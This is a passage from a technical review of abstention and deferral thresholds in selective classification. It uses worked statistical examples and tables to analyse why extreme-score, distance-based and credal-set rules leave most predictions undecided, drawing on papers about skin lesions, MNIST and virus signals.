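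The first dataset, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, separates benign from malignant lesions. The second, from the ISIC 2019 skin-image challenge, separates melanoma from everything else.

| | Kaggle | ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 660 | 1,808 |
| Sent to the second stage | 232 | 375 |
| Still uncertain | 117 | 115 |
| Coverage | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| Selective risk | 11.05% | 9.04% |

The second stage halved the number of undecided Kaggle images and cut undecided ISIC images by more than two-thirds. Running undecided images through other networks can therefore shrink the abstention zone without taking up a clinician's time, though it requires more computation. Abdar and colleagues contrast their referral rates with those of Mobiny and colleagues, whose system reached 90% accuracy by sending 35% of images to physicians. But that system had to distinguish seven kinds of lesion, which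 is harder than choosing between two.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. On the Kaggle dataset, the best single architecture averaged 89.00% accuracy on all images over several training runs. The full system abstained on 18% of the images and was 88.95% accurate on the rest, so it was no more accurate than the single architecture. On the ISIC dataset, the best single architecture was 87.33% accurate on all images, and the full system was 90.96% accurate on those it answered. Part of that improvement may come from combining networks rather than from abstaining. Abdar and colleagues don't report the combination's accuracy on all images, which would help separate the two effects.

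One of the ISIC figures also conflicts with the others. The second stage's reported accuracy is 99.61% on the 260 images it settled, but it reportedly identified 91% of the melanomas and 90% of the other lesions. Accuracy is a weighted average of those two rates, so it can't be higher than about 91%. If the second stage's accuracy was 90%, the accuracy of the whole system would fall from 90.96% to about 89.5%.

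Abdar and colleagues note that most of the 117 undecided Kaggle images were malignant. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 180 of the 543 images the system classified were malignant. The test set contained 300 malignant images, so nearly all the undecided ones would be malignant, and clinicians would have to diagnose about four in ten of the malignant lesions themselves. The system called about 25 of the malignant lesions it classified benign.

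## Why extreme-score thresholds leave most outputs without a verdict

Samake and Boulmane's rule, as Hasan and colleagues print it, accepts a prediction only if it scores at least as high as every correct prediction used to set the threshold. Hardly any new predictions score that high, however accurate the network is, so the system rejects or abstains on nearly all of them. Improving the score mostly turns rejections into abstentions.

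### The chance of beating every earlier right prediction

Suppose n right predictions set the threshold, and the network then makes one more right prediction on an input from the same source. One of these n + 1 predictions has the highest score. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the one, because only the order of arrival distinguishes the new prediction from the earlier ones. The new prediction therefore passes with probability

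1 / (n + 1)

*VAE-Inf* (2026) proves more generally that a new score is at or below the k-th lowest of n earlier scores with probability k/(n + 1). Setting k to n gives the formula above. The probability doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or how the score is calculated, so the cosine score, the highest probability and a random number would all give correct predictions the same chance of acceptance.

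In the earlier example, three correct "husky" predictions set the threshold, so a new correct one would have a one-in-four chance of passing. With 9,000 correct predictions, the chance is one in 9,001. If those 9,000 are split equally among ten classes, each with its own threshold, the chance is one in 901. So collecting more labelled data makes the system accept fewer predictions. To accept half of all correct predictions in a class, the developer would have to set that class's threshold from a single correct prediction.

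Rank probabilities like these are averages over possible calibration sets, as in conformal prediction (*Beyond Validity*, 2026), so a particular set might give an unusually low threshold. But with 9,000 right predictions in the set, the chance that more than 0.05% of new right predictions pass is only 0.9995⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%.

### A better score produces more abstentions

The highest wrong score separates rejection from abstention. An invented network that is right 90% of the time shows how this affects the two zones. Its calibration set contains 9,000 right predictions and 1,000 wrong ones. The wrong scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The right scores have the same spread but a higher mean. The results in the table are calculated from these distributions, with each threshold set at its median. The median for the highest of 1,000 wrong scores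 is 3.20.

| Mean of right scores | Chance that a right prediction outscores a wrong one | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | about 0.01% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | about 0.01% | 62% | 38% |
| 4 | 99.8% | about 0.01% | 29% | 71% |
| 8 | almost 100% | about 0.01% | 10% | 90% |

With a mean of 2, the system discards nine in ten predictions as probably wrong, but 89% of those are right. That is almost the same as the network's overall accuracy, so a rejection is very weak evidence that a prediction is wrong.

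When the right predictions have a mean score of 8, the score separates right from wrong almost perfectly. The lowest score among the 9,000 right predictions is typically about 4.2, well above the highest score among the wrong ones, so a single threshold of 3.7 would sort nearly every prediction correctly. Yet the rule as printed abstains on 90% of predictions, nearly all of them right, so near-total abstention under this rule can indicate an excellent score.

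### Accepting above the highest wrong score

A more natural rule swaps the roles of the two groups, accepting predictions that score above every wrong prediction in the calibration set and rejecting those that score below every right one. When the mean of the right scores is 8, this rule needs no abstention zone, because any threshold between 3.2 and 4.2 accepts the right predictions and rejects the wrong ones.

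When the mean is 2, the two groups overlap, and the system abstains on most predictions. The next table changes only the size of the calibration set and keeps the same network, with its 90% accuracy.

| Labelled examples | Upper threshold | Lower threshold | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | −0.42 | 63% | 4% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | −1.17 | 29% | 1% | 70% |
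| 10,000 | 3.20 | −1.78 | 10% | 0.4% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | −2.32 | 3% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | −2.81 | 0.9% | 0.03% | 99% |

More data widens the abstain zone because a new example can raise the highest score among wrong predictions or lower the lowest score among correct ones, but can never do the reverse. Going from 10,000 examples to a million raises the upper threshold by only 1.15, but so few correct predictions score that high that coverage falls to about a twelfth of its earlier level.

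The rule also becomes stricter as the data grow. By the rank argument, a new wrong prediction has a 1 in 11 chance of passing when ten wrong predictions set the threshold, and a 1 in 100,001 chance when 100,000 do. A developer who labels more data to get a more accurate threshold is therefore also demanding a lower error rate, perhaps without realising it.

The scores of correct and wrong predictions also overlap in real data. When Gogulapati ranked 10,000 test images by entropy, eight of the network's 708 errors were among the 5,000 predictions with the lowest entropy. If those eight were spread evenly through the 5,000, the first would rank about 556th on average, and a threshold that stopped just before it would accept under 6% of the images. Errors are probably rarer at the lowest entropies, so the true figure may be higher. The threshold set for a 5% error target accepted 84.8% of the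 images, with a selective risk of 2.05%.

### Mislabelled examples

An extreme score depends on a single example, so one bad label can move a threshold a long way. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes an arithmetic question that mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are. The answer key gives 2. A model that answers 14 with complete confidence is marked wrong, and its confidence score may become the upper threshold for every later question.

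Labeling errors reduce coverage most when the score separates right and wrong predictions well. If the scores of right predictions have a mean of 8 and the labels are accurate, the natural rule accepts 90% of predictions. If a bad label makes one right prediction count as wrong, its score becomes the upper threshold. That score comes from the same distribution as those of other right predictions, so a new right prediction exceeds it only half the time, and average coverage drops to 45%. With k such errors, a new right prediction exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(k + 1), so ten errors reduce average coverage to about 8%.

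Standard test sets contain many more than ten wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and had five crowd workers check each label they reviewed. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. They found 54 wrong labels among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 585 among the 10,000 for CIFAR-100, and 2,916 among 50,000 ImageNet images. At the CIFAR-10 rate of 0.54%, about 49 of the 9,000 right predictions in the example would count as wrong. With a mean of 2, the upper threshold would rise from 3.20 to 4.20 and coverage would fall from 10% to 1.3%.

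As models improve, bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. On most of the 15 benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues examined, label noise could explain more than half of the models' failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs. It found that 42% to 48% of the errors counted against the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

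Rechecking labels for a strict threshold takes little work, because only the highest-scoring errors affect the threshold. But checking only errors makes the network look better than it is, because it misses wrong predictions that match a wrong label and so count as right. Vendrow and colleagues give their counts as lower bounds for a similar reason, since they inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong.

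### Heavy tails and tied scores

Even with perfect labels, some networks make very confident mistakes, which Pugnana and colleagues name as the main concern about using the highest probability as a score. We can calculate the effect by giving the wrong scores a heavier tail, which makes extreme values more common. With a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 1,000 wrong scores is typically 6.7 instead of 3.2.

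If the scores of correct predictions are still normal with a mean of 2, the system accepts about seven predictions in 100,000, and 98% of those are wrong. This problem doesn't show up in the calibration set, which contains no errors above the threshold but usually contains no correct predictions there either. In this case, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 makes the accepted predictions less reliable, because only the scores of wrong predictions have a long tail.

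Tied scores cause a different problem. In a two-class network, a gap of 10 between the logits gives a highest probability of 0.99995. A gap of 20 gives 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision. Predictions keep their order until rounding occurs, but afterwards a right prediction and a wrong one can have the same score. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that softmax scores carry little further signal once the highest probability is above about 0.99.

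In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest class probability rounds to 1. They used a vision transformer, a type of image network, that was 98.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. The highest probability rounded to 1 for 92% of predictions in 16-bit arithmetic, 82% in 32-bit and 2% in 64-bit. The chance that a correct prediction scored higher than an incorrect one, counting ties as half, was 69% in 16-bit, 86% in 32-bit and 95% in 64-bit. They recommend calculating the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic or applying temperature scaling first.

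When most scores equal 1, the outcome depends on how the developer treats scores equal to a threshold. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) shows that ties can only reduce the chance of a new score strictly exceeding a threshold taken from earlier ones. The printed rule also accepts scores equal to the threshold, so ties raise the chance of acceptance. If the transformer gave at least one right and one wrong prediction a probability of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, both thresholds would be 1. The 82% of predictions at that value would then qualify for both acceptance and rejection, and the rest would qualify only for rejection. The natural rule, which accepts scores above the highest wrong one, would accept nothing. If it also accepted scores equal to the highest wrong one, it would accept 82% of predictions, including the confident mistakes.

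More labelled data can't break ties between scores. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses a strict rank test to flag machine-written passages and notes that a constant score can never trigger an alert, however large the calibration set. Ties also limit which coverage levels a developer can choose. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy was zero on most prompts, so no threshold could lower coverage to the 47.6% needed for one comparison.

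Recalibration can also create ties. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked language models to state their confidence as a whole number, then applied isotonic regression. This method replaces the stated values with probabilities that rise in steps. On average, it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five. In the worst cases only one level was left, so any threshold would accept either every answer or none.

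### Thresholds that tolerate some errors

A developer can use the same scores but allow a small share of errors in each zone. Return to normal wrong scores with a mean of 0 and right scores with a mean of 2. At 90% accuracy, the odds that a prediction with score x is right are

9 · e^(2x − 2) to 1

Correct and wrong predictions are equally likely at x = −0.10. Below that score, a prediction is more likely to be wrong than right, so it is reasonable to reject it. If the developer allows a selective risk of 1% among accepted predictions, the acceptance threshold is 1.54. The table shows what the three rules would do with 10,000 new predictions. The two extreme-score rules use thresholds from 10,000 labelled examples.

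| Rule | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Rejected | Right among rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed rule (highest right and highest wrong scores) | 1 | 0 | 8,959 | 7,960 | 1,040 |
| Natural rule (highest wrong and lowest right scores) | 1,041 | 1 | 38 | 1 | 8,921 |
| 1% selective risk, reject if more likely wrong | 6,149 | 61 | 622 | 161 | 3,229 |

The tolerant rule accepts 61% of predictions, rejects 6% and abstains on 32%. Compared with the natural rule, it reduces the abstention zone by almost two-thirds without changing the network or the score. It accepts 61 wrong predictions, and about a quarter of the predictions it rejects are right. If rejecting a right prediction has serious consequences, the developer can lower the rejection threshold so that the rule abstains on more of these cases.

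The tolerant rule also works when the wrong scores are heavy-tailed. The upper threshold for a 1% selective risk is then 1.12, and the system accepts 74% of predictions. Coverage is higher than with the normal distribution because the rescaled t distribution puts more scores near zero, and the few extreme scores account for only a small part of the 1% allowance.

On real data, a rejection zone may have to be narrow. Gogulapati reports 281 errors at 90% coverage when images are ranked by entropy, which leaves 427 errors among the 1,000 least trusted images. The other 57% of those predictions were right, so rejecting all 1,000 would discard more right predictions than wrong ones.

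The developer can also set the threshold at a percentile of the wrong scores instead of the highest one. Setting it at the tenth-highest of 1,000 wrong scores lets through about 1% of wrong predictions. In the example, this threshold is about 2.33, and the system accepts 34% of predictions with a selective risk of 0.3%. With 100,000 wrong scores, the threshold would be the 1,000th-highest, which is almost the same value, so coverage stays near 34% as the data grow.

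A percentile threshold is less sensitive to bad labels than an extreme-score threshold. One mislabelled example barely moves it, but the 49 expected at the CIFAR-10 rate would raise it to about 2.9 and cut coverage from 34% to 16%. A percentile threshold also requires enough wrong predictions. By the formula in *VAE-Inf*, a 1% limit needs at least 99, and with fewer the threshold is infinite. Gogulapati's calibration set of 1,000 images contained only 81 errors, so a 1% limit would accept nothing, while a 5% limit would put the threshold at the fourth-highest score among the wrong predictions.

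The tolerant thresholds in the example come from known distributions. In practice, developers have to estimate thresholds from data, and a guarantee such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's requires a margin for sampling error. Shen tried to certify thresholds for 11 language models on two sets of questions, using 200 labelled questions from each set. At a 20% error limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed. One was the largest Qwen2.5 model on the science questions, where it answered 99.8% of them and got 8.1% of those answers wrong. At a 10% limit, no combination passed, so even this model would defer every question, although its actual error rate was below the limit. Tolerating some errors prevents near-total abstention only if the developer has enough data to show that the model meets the target.

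### When strictness is worth its price

The argument for strict thresholds is that some errors are unacceptable, so a system should act only where it has never been seen to fail. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) take this position in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*. They set each class's threshold to exclude every wrong prediction in the training data, and they expect accepted predictions to be 100% accurate. This rule is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to choose an acceptable number of errors.

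The threshold does not guarantee 100% accuracy on new data. When it is set at the highest of 1,000 wrong scores, one in 1,001 new wrong predictions still passes on average. In the example with a mean of 2, about one accepted prediction in 1,000 is wrong. The calibration set may also be unlucky. There is a 5% chance that it produces a threshold that more than 0.3% of wrong predictions pass, which is three times the average.

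The rank argument also limits only the share of wrong predictions that pass, and these can still make up a large share of the accepted predictions. Suppose the scores are random numbers. About nine of the 9,000 right predictions in the calibration set will score above all 1,000 wrong ones, so the threshold appears to let no errors through. On new data, right and wrong predictions pass at the same rate of one in 1,001, so 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong, the same as if the system had accepted everything. Finding no errors above the threshold in the calibration set is therefore weak evidence unless many right predictions also scored above it.

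Chow's rule gives how much worse an error must be than an abstention for a strict threshold to be optimal. At a score of 3.20, the odds of being right are about 729 to 1, so the threshold is optimal if an error is about 730 times as bad as an abstention. With 100 labelled examples, the same strict rule for setting the threshold implies a ratio of about 25, and with a million examples, about 7,300. These ratios differ only because the number of labelled examples differs, since an error does the same harm in all three cases.

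Compared with the 1% target, the strict threshold from 10,000 examples withholds about 5,100 more predictions in every 10,000 and prevents about 61 errors. If each withheld prediction needs one review, that is 84 reviews per error prevented. A hospital might accept that many reviews to avoid a missed cancer, while a photo-sorting service probably would not. Even if one error is as bad as exactly 84 reviews, a threshold of 2.11 would be better than both. It would accept 41% of predictions with a selective risk of 0.4%, and the sum of reviews and errors, counting each error as 84 reviews, would be about a fifth lower than with either of the other thresholds.

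Forbidding errors amounts to giving them an infinite penalty. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) makes this point about the "knows what it knows" framework, in which a learner may abstain but must never answer wrongly. Examples arrive one at a time, and the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always right. It answers when all the remaining rules agree; otherwise, it abstains and sees the label. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with 1,000 candidates abstains at most 999 times.

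Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, describe how a learner can abstain less if it is allowed a few mistakes. With N candidate rules, it needs N − 1 abstentions if no mistakes are allowed, but about (k + 1) · N^(1/(k + 1)) if k are allowed. For 1,000 rules, that is 999 abstentions with no mistakes, about 63 with one, and 30 with two.

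In this setting, more labels make a strict learner answer more often, because they eliminate rules and reduce disagreement. El-Yaniv and Wiener's noise-free version works the same way. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains that answering only where all the remaining rules agree gives the highest coverage without errors. With an extreme-score threshold, however, the network is already fixed, so new labels only add chances to find a more confident mistake.

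The strict learner's advantage depends on the list containing a perfect rule. Rabanser and Papernot's account of selective classifiers' shortcomings includes a term for inputs whose labels are uncertain even when the true probabilities are known. Zhang and Chaudhuri also study cases where the best available rule is wrong on up to l examples. They prove that, for some finite lists of rules, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least l mistakes.

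## Scores based on distance, and how much they defer

A softmax vector can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each class. Correct "husky" predictions tend to lie close together near (1, 0, 0), the point of complete certainty, so a new prediction's distance from that region can serve as a score. Two methods from 2025 use such distances, and a third measures how widely the outputs of several networks spread.

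### Distance to the centre of a class

Sikar and colleagues, who proposed the strict threshold described earlier, average the softmax vectors of the correct predictions for each class to find that class's centre. For a new input, they measure the straight-line distance from the output to the centre of the predicted class and answer "unknown" if it reaches a set limit. The score is the negative of this distance. The method has only one limit, so it has an abstention zone but no rejection zone.

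The two correct "husky" predictions used earlier, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), have their centre at (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The prediction for the husky photograph, (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), is 0.25 from that centre. A completely certain "husky" prediction, (1, 0, 0), is 0.18 away, farther than the less certain (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), which is 0.04 away. The score therefore penalises outputs that are more certain than average as well as those that are less certain. The effect is smaller when the centres are close to certainty, as they are for accurate networks.

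Sikar and colleagues tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and a much smaller network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also gave the digit network 550 digits and 2,860 letters from another handwriting collection, and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs converted to MNIST's format. The table gives the share of each set that they excluded at various distances. The first two columns cover the images used to train the networks, so the excluded share might be higher for new images of the same kind.

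| Distance limit | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Other digits | Letters | Photographs given to the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 17.0% | 47.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 14.0% | 32.8% | 72.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 6.1% | 27.6% | 53.0% | 93.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 8.2% | 32.2% | 61.3% | 97.0% |

The exclusions in the last two columns are all desirable, since no digit is the right label for a letter or a photograph of a frog. Most exclusions in the first two columns are undesirable. At a limit of 0.05, the method excludes 4,944 MNIST images, and the reported ratios of right to wrong predictions imply that only about 840 of them were misread. Excluding these images lowers the error rate among accepted images from 1.5% to 0.16%. For CIFAR-10, about 160 of the 577 excluded predictions were wrong. Sikar and colleagues give no accuracy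 for the 550 other digits, so it isn't clear how many of those exclusions were desirable.

Even at a threshold of 0.05, the digit network accepts 1,106 letters. One handwritten z is only 0.009 from the centre for the digit 2, although the average lower-case z is 0.21 away. The distance measures how typical the softmax vector is, and an unfamiliar shape can produce a typical vector. If a system received equal numbers of MNIST digits and letters, about 30% of the predictions it accepted would be digit labels for letters.

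### The strict threshold depends on which centre is used

Sikar and colleagues define the strict threshold for a class as the smallest distance from a wrong prediction to the class's centre. Their 2025 paper gives results for fixed distances but no coverage for this threshold. *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) does give coverage, with strict thresholds between 0.685 and 0.725 for the ten digits. Only 4 of the 9,838 correct predictions on test images (0.04%) lay at or beyond these thresholds, and the share for CIFAR-10 was the same. Such a threshold would exclude every known error while still accepting almost all correct predictions, so it would not lead to near-total abstention.

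However, the distances for errors appear to be measured from the centre of the true digit, which is unknown when the model is in use. The 2024 results for the digit 0 cover 5,890 correct predictions and 33 errors, together all 5,923 zeros in the training set, so the errors are grouped by true digit. The errors' average distance is about 1.0. A confident error would be far from the true digit's centre but close to the predicted digit's.

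Measured from the true class, a threshold near 0.7 follows from geometry. In a wrong prediction, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has at most 0.5. The closest such output to certainty about the true class splits the probability evenly between two classes, at a distance of

√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707

A misclassified output must be at least 0.707 away from complete certainty about the true class, however poor the network is. The reported thresholds differ slightly from 0.707 because the centres are averages and lie a little way from complete certainty.

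In use, the system has to measure distance from the centre of the predicted class, as in the 2025 results for fixed distances. A limit of 0.7 then excludes only 75 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, although the network misclassified 926 of the 60,000. Even if all 75 were errors, the system would accept the other 851, and the error rate would fall only from 1.54% to 1.42%. With the 2024 thresholds used this way, there would be almost no abstention zone, and the system would accept nearly every mistake.

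A strict threshold on distance from the predicted class would have to be much smaller, because about 87 errors remain within 0.05 of a centre. For the digit 2, the median distance of a correct prediction in the 2024 results was 0.021. A single error at 0.009, the distance of the letter z, would therefore put more than half of the correctly read 2s in the abstention zone. Like any threshold set by an extreme score, this one could only tighten as the developer labelled more data.

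Fixed thresholds also affect some classes more than others. At a tenth of the 2024 thresholds, or about 0.07, the system would still accept more than 97% of 0s and 1s but only 84% of 8s. Correct predictions of 8 are, on average, about four times as far from their centre as correct predictions of 1. Sikar and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to experts in each field, who can weigh the cost of human review.

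### Fisher–Rao distance to a certain answer

Gene therapy uses adeno-associated viruses to carry DNA into cells, and manufacturers need to know whether each particle is empty or carries single-stranded or double-stranded DNA. In *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, Das, Dasgupta and Dutta classify the particles from electrical signals recorded with a tiny pore. They call their abstention zone a neutral zone and send cases that fall in it to a person.

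Their method begins by calibrating the softmax vector. It takes the logarithm of each probability's ratio to the last class's probability, applies a linear correction fitted to labelled examples, and converts the results back into probabilities. It then measures how far the corrected vector p is from a certain answer q, using the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions:

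d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(p_i q_i))

The certain answer has a probability of 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. Every term in the sum is therefore zero except the one for the predicted class, which leaves

d = 2 arccos(√p_max)

The reliability score is R = exp(−d), where d is the distance. If the husky photograph's vector needed no correction, its distance would be 1.23 and its score 0.29. This score is below the study's threshold of 0.445, so the system would defer the photograph.

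The score depends only on the highest calibrated probability. The vectors (0.60, 0.40, 0) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) both score 0.25, although their straight-line distances from a certain answer are 0.57 and 0.49. R rises whenever the highest probability rises, so R and the highest probability rank predictions in the same order. The study's threshold is therefore equivalent to requiring a highest probability of about 0.84, the figure given earlier. If the probabilities are exact, this is Chow's rule with an error treated as about six times as bad as a deferral.

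Das and colleagues acknowledge this relation. They found that entropy and highest probability detected errors about as well as R did, with a right prediction outscoring a wrong one about 80% of the time. They argue that R's advantage is its theoretical guarantees.

### Checking the virus results

The test set contained 310 signals. The counts are consistent with the reported percentages:

| | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
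|---|---|---|---|
| All signals, before calibration | 310 | 52 | 16.8% |
| All signals, after calibration | 310 | 51 | 16.5% |
| Deferred | 107 | 37 | 34.6% |
| Decided automatically | 203 | 14 | 6.9% |

The system deferred its predictions on 34.5% of the signals. These included 37 of the 51 errors (72.5%), and the other 70 were correct. Calibration corrected only one prediction, so deferral accounted for almost all of the fall in the error rate from 16.8% to 6.9%.

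The calibration method made little difference to how many errors remained. Das and colleagues compared their method with three standard ones and with no calibration, deferring 34.5% of the signals each time. The reported percentages imply that 14 or 15 errors remained in every case, which is too few to show that one calibration method is better than another.

Das and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% error rate among automated decisions, but the error rate in testing was 6.9%. They chose the threshold on the 1,241 signals used to train the network, which probably made it too lenient. The difference could also be due to chance, since a true error rate of 5% would produce 14 or more errors among 203 decisions about one time in seven.

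The next table shows how much deferral lower error rates would have required on the test signals.

| Deferred | Error rate among automated decisions |
|---|---|
| 26.8% | 8.4% |
| 34.5% | 6.9% |
| 41.3% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| about 80% | 0% |

Meeting the 5% target would have required deferring between 41% and 50% of signals. At 50%, six errors remain. Setting the threshold above every known error would defer about 93 more signals, bringing the total to four in five. Das and colleagues call this much deferral impractical.

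A test set of this size also leaves the error rate uncertain. Das and colleagues describe 310 signals as about five times the 61 that their theory requires. That requirement is for estimating the average reliability score, not the error rate, to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and the inequality they use, Hoeffding's, gives 243 signals, not 61. By the binomial bound used for guaranteed risk, 14 errors among 203 decisions show only that the true error rate is below about 10.6%, with 95% confidence. When Das and colleagues repeated the analysis on five divisions of the data, the error rate averaged 7.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points.

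### Credal classification and loose bounds

Networks trained for the same task may give different probabilities for one input. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) keep all of these probability vectors and every weighted average of them. Together these form a credal set, the distributions that the system treats as plausible. They define total uncertainty as the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, in bits, so it can't exceed log₂ k for k classes.

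Finding the highest entropy usually requires numerical optimisation, so they also give bounds that are quick to calculate. The lower bound L is the highest entropy among the individual networks' vectors. Averaging the vectors of S networks can raise the entropy above L by at most log₂ S bits, so the upper bound is

U = min(log₂ k, L + log₂ S)

The developer sets a threshold τ somewhat below log₂ k. If U is at or below τ, the system answers. If L is above τ, the system abstains because the input's uncertainty is definitely too high. If τ lies between the two bounds, the system also abstains, because the uncertainty could be on either side of the threshold.

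Suppose one network gives the husky photograph its usual vector and a second gives (0.70, 0.22, 0.08). The first vector has the higher entropy, so L is 1.20 bits. Adding log₂ 2 = 1 would give 2.20, which exceeds the three-class maximum of 1.58, so U is set to 1.58. With τ at 90% of that maximum, or 1.43, the threshold lies between L and U and the system abstains. But the exact total uncertainty is 1.20 bits, because no average of the two vectors has a higher entropy than the first, so the system would answer if it used the exact value.

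The exact calculation removes the abstention, but the resulting answer might not be useful. Caprio and colleagues return the smallest set of labels that has a high enough probability, such as 95%, under every distribution in the credal set. Husky and labrador together reach only 91% under the first network, so the system would return all three breeds.

With two classes, the loose upper bound makes the system abstain on every input if the threshold is below 1 bit. The maximum entropy is 1 bit, and two networks already add log₂ 2 = 1, so U is 1 even when both networks are certain of the same answer. Caprio and colleagues point this out and give an exact formula for two classes. If two networks put the probability of "malignant" at 0.95 and 0.99, the highest entropy comes from 0.95, the value closer to 0.5, and total uncertainty is 0.29 bits.

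With more classes, adding networks can cause the same problem. For ten classes, a threshold τ at 90% of the maximum is 2.99 bits. Eight networks with slightly different outputs add log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the upper bound, so it always exceeds the threshold, however confident the networks are. Adding networks to make a system more reliable could therefore stop it from ever answering.

Caprio and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST with this 90% threshold. The system answered 95.60% of the 10,000 test images with the loose bounds and 99.96% with numerical optimisation. Abstentions fell from about 440 images to 4, so the loose bounds accounted for about 99% of the original abstentions.

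Abstaining under the loose bounds still lowered the error rate from 1.89% on all images to about 0.79% on those the system answered, so about 113 of the 440 abstentions prevented a mistake. The four abstentions under numerical optimisation could have prevented at most four mistakes, leaving an error rate of at least 1.85%.

With three networks, the loose rule is equivalent to an ordinary threshold on L. Since log₂ 3 is 1.58, U is at most 2.99 exactly when L is at most 1.40. The system therefore abstains whenever the most uncertain network's entropy is above 1.40 bits, which is much stricter than the 2.99 the developer chose. A developer who wants the extra abstentions can set that limit directly, so that it doesn't change with the number of networks.

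Caprio and colleagues also describe a version that uses one network after calibration. It builds a set of distributions by letting each class probability grow by up to a chosen factor and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. To choose the factor, they compare this set with the credal set from several networks on unlabelled calibration images, and limit the average discrepancy to a value such as 0.02. With fewer than 50 calibration images, the procedure can't certify that limit and falls back on the set of all possible distributions. Total uncertainty is then at its maximum, so the system abstains on every input. With 5,000 calibration images, it answered 96.36% of the test images, and the error rate fell from 2.73% on all images to 1.39% on those it answered.

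### What fills each abstention zone

With a fixed distance limit, the share of predictions in the abstention zone depends on how tightly a network's outputs cluster around the centres. At a limit of 0.05, Sikar and colleagues' vision transformer leaves 1.2% of predictions undecided, and the digit network leaves 8.2%. The transformer is more accurate, which explains part of the difference. But a network whose outputs were all closer to certainty would also leave fewer predictions undecided, even if it made as many mistakes.

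Das and colleagues avoid much of this problem by choosing the threshold from an error target, so it rises and falls with the scores. Their abstention zone is large because the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap. Shrinking it requires a better classifier, a score that better separates right from wrong predictions, or a higher error target. Caprio and colleagues shrank their abstention zone by computing the same uncertainty more precisely.

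The next table compares the abstained predictions in each case. The last column divides their error rate by the error rate on all inputs.

| Method and data | Abstained | Error rate on all inputs | Error rate among abstained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit of 0.05, CIFAR-10 training images | 1.2% | 0.5% | 28% | 55 |
| Distance limit of 0.05, MNIST training images | 8.2% | 1.5% | 17% | 11 |
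| Reliability score, virus signals | 34.5% | 16.5% | 35% | 2.1 |
| Credal set with loose bounds, MNIST test images | 4.4% | 1.9% | 26% | 14 |

In every case, most deferred predictions were correct, so reviewers would spend most of their time confirming correct answers. The ratios can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ and a high overall error rate limits how large the ratio can be. For the virus signals, the ratio could not exceed about 6 even if every deferred prediction were wrong. It was 2.1, meaning deferred signals were only about twice as likely to be misclassified as the average signal, so the system had to defer many signals to remove most of the errors.

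## Language models and changed data: when confidence does not separate right from wrong

A language model can answer most questions correctly and still have a confidence score that barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Under a strict error limit, the model then has to abstain on nearly every question, even if the developer has plenty of labelled examples and a sensible threshold rule. Replacing the score can recover much of the lost coverage. When the data changes, a threshold that worked on the old questions may let through many more errors on the new ones.

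### A model that checks its own answers

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared three scores on multiple-choice questions. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Phalod used these probabilities to rate each answer option and took the highest-rated option as the model's answer.

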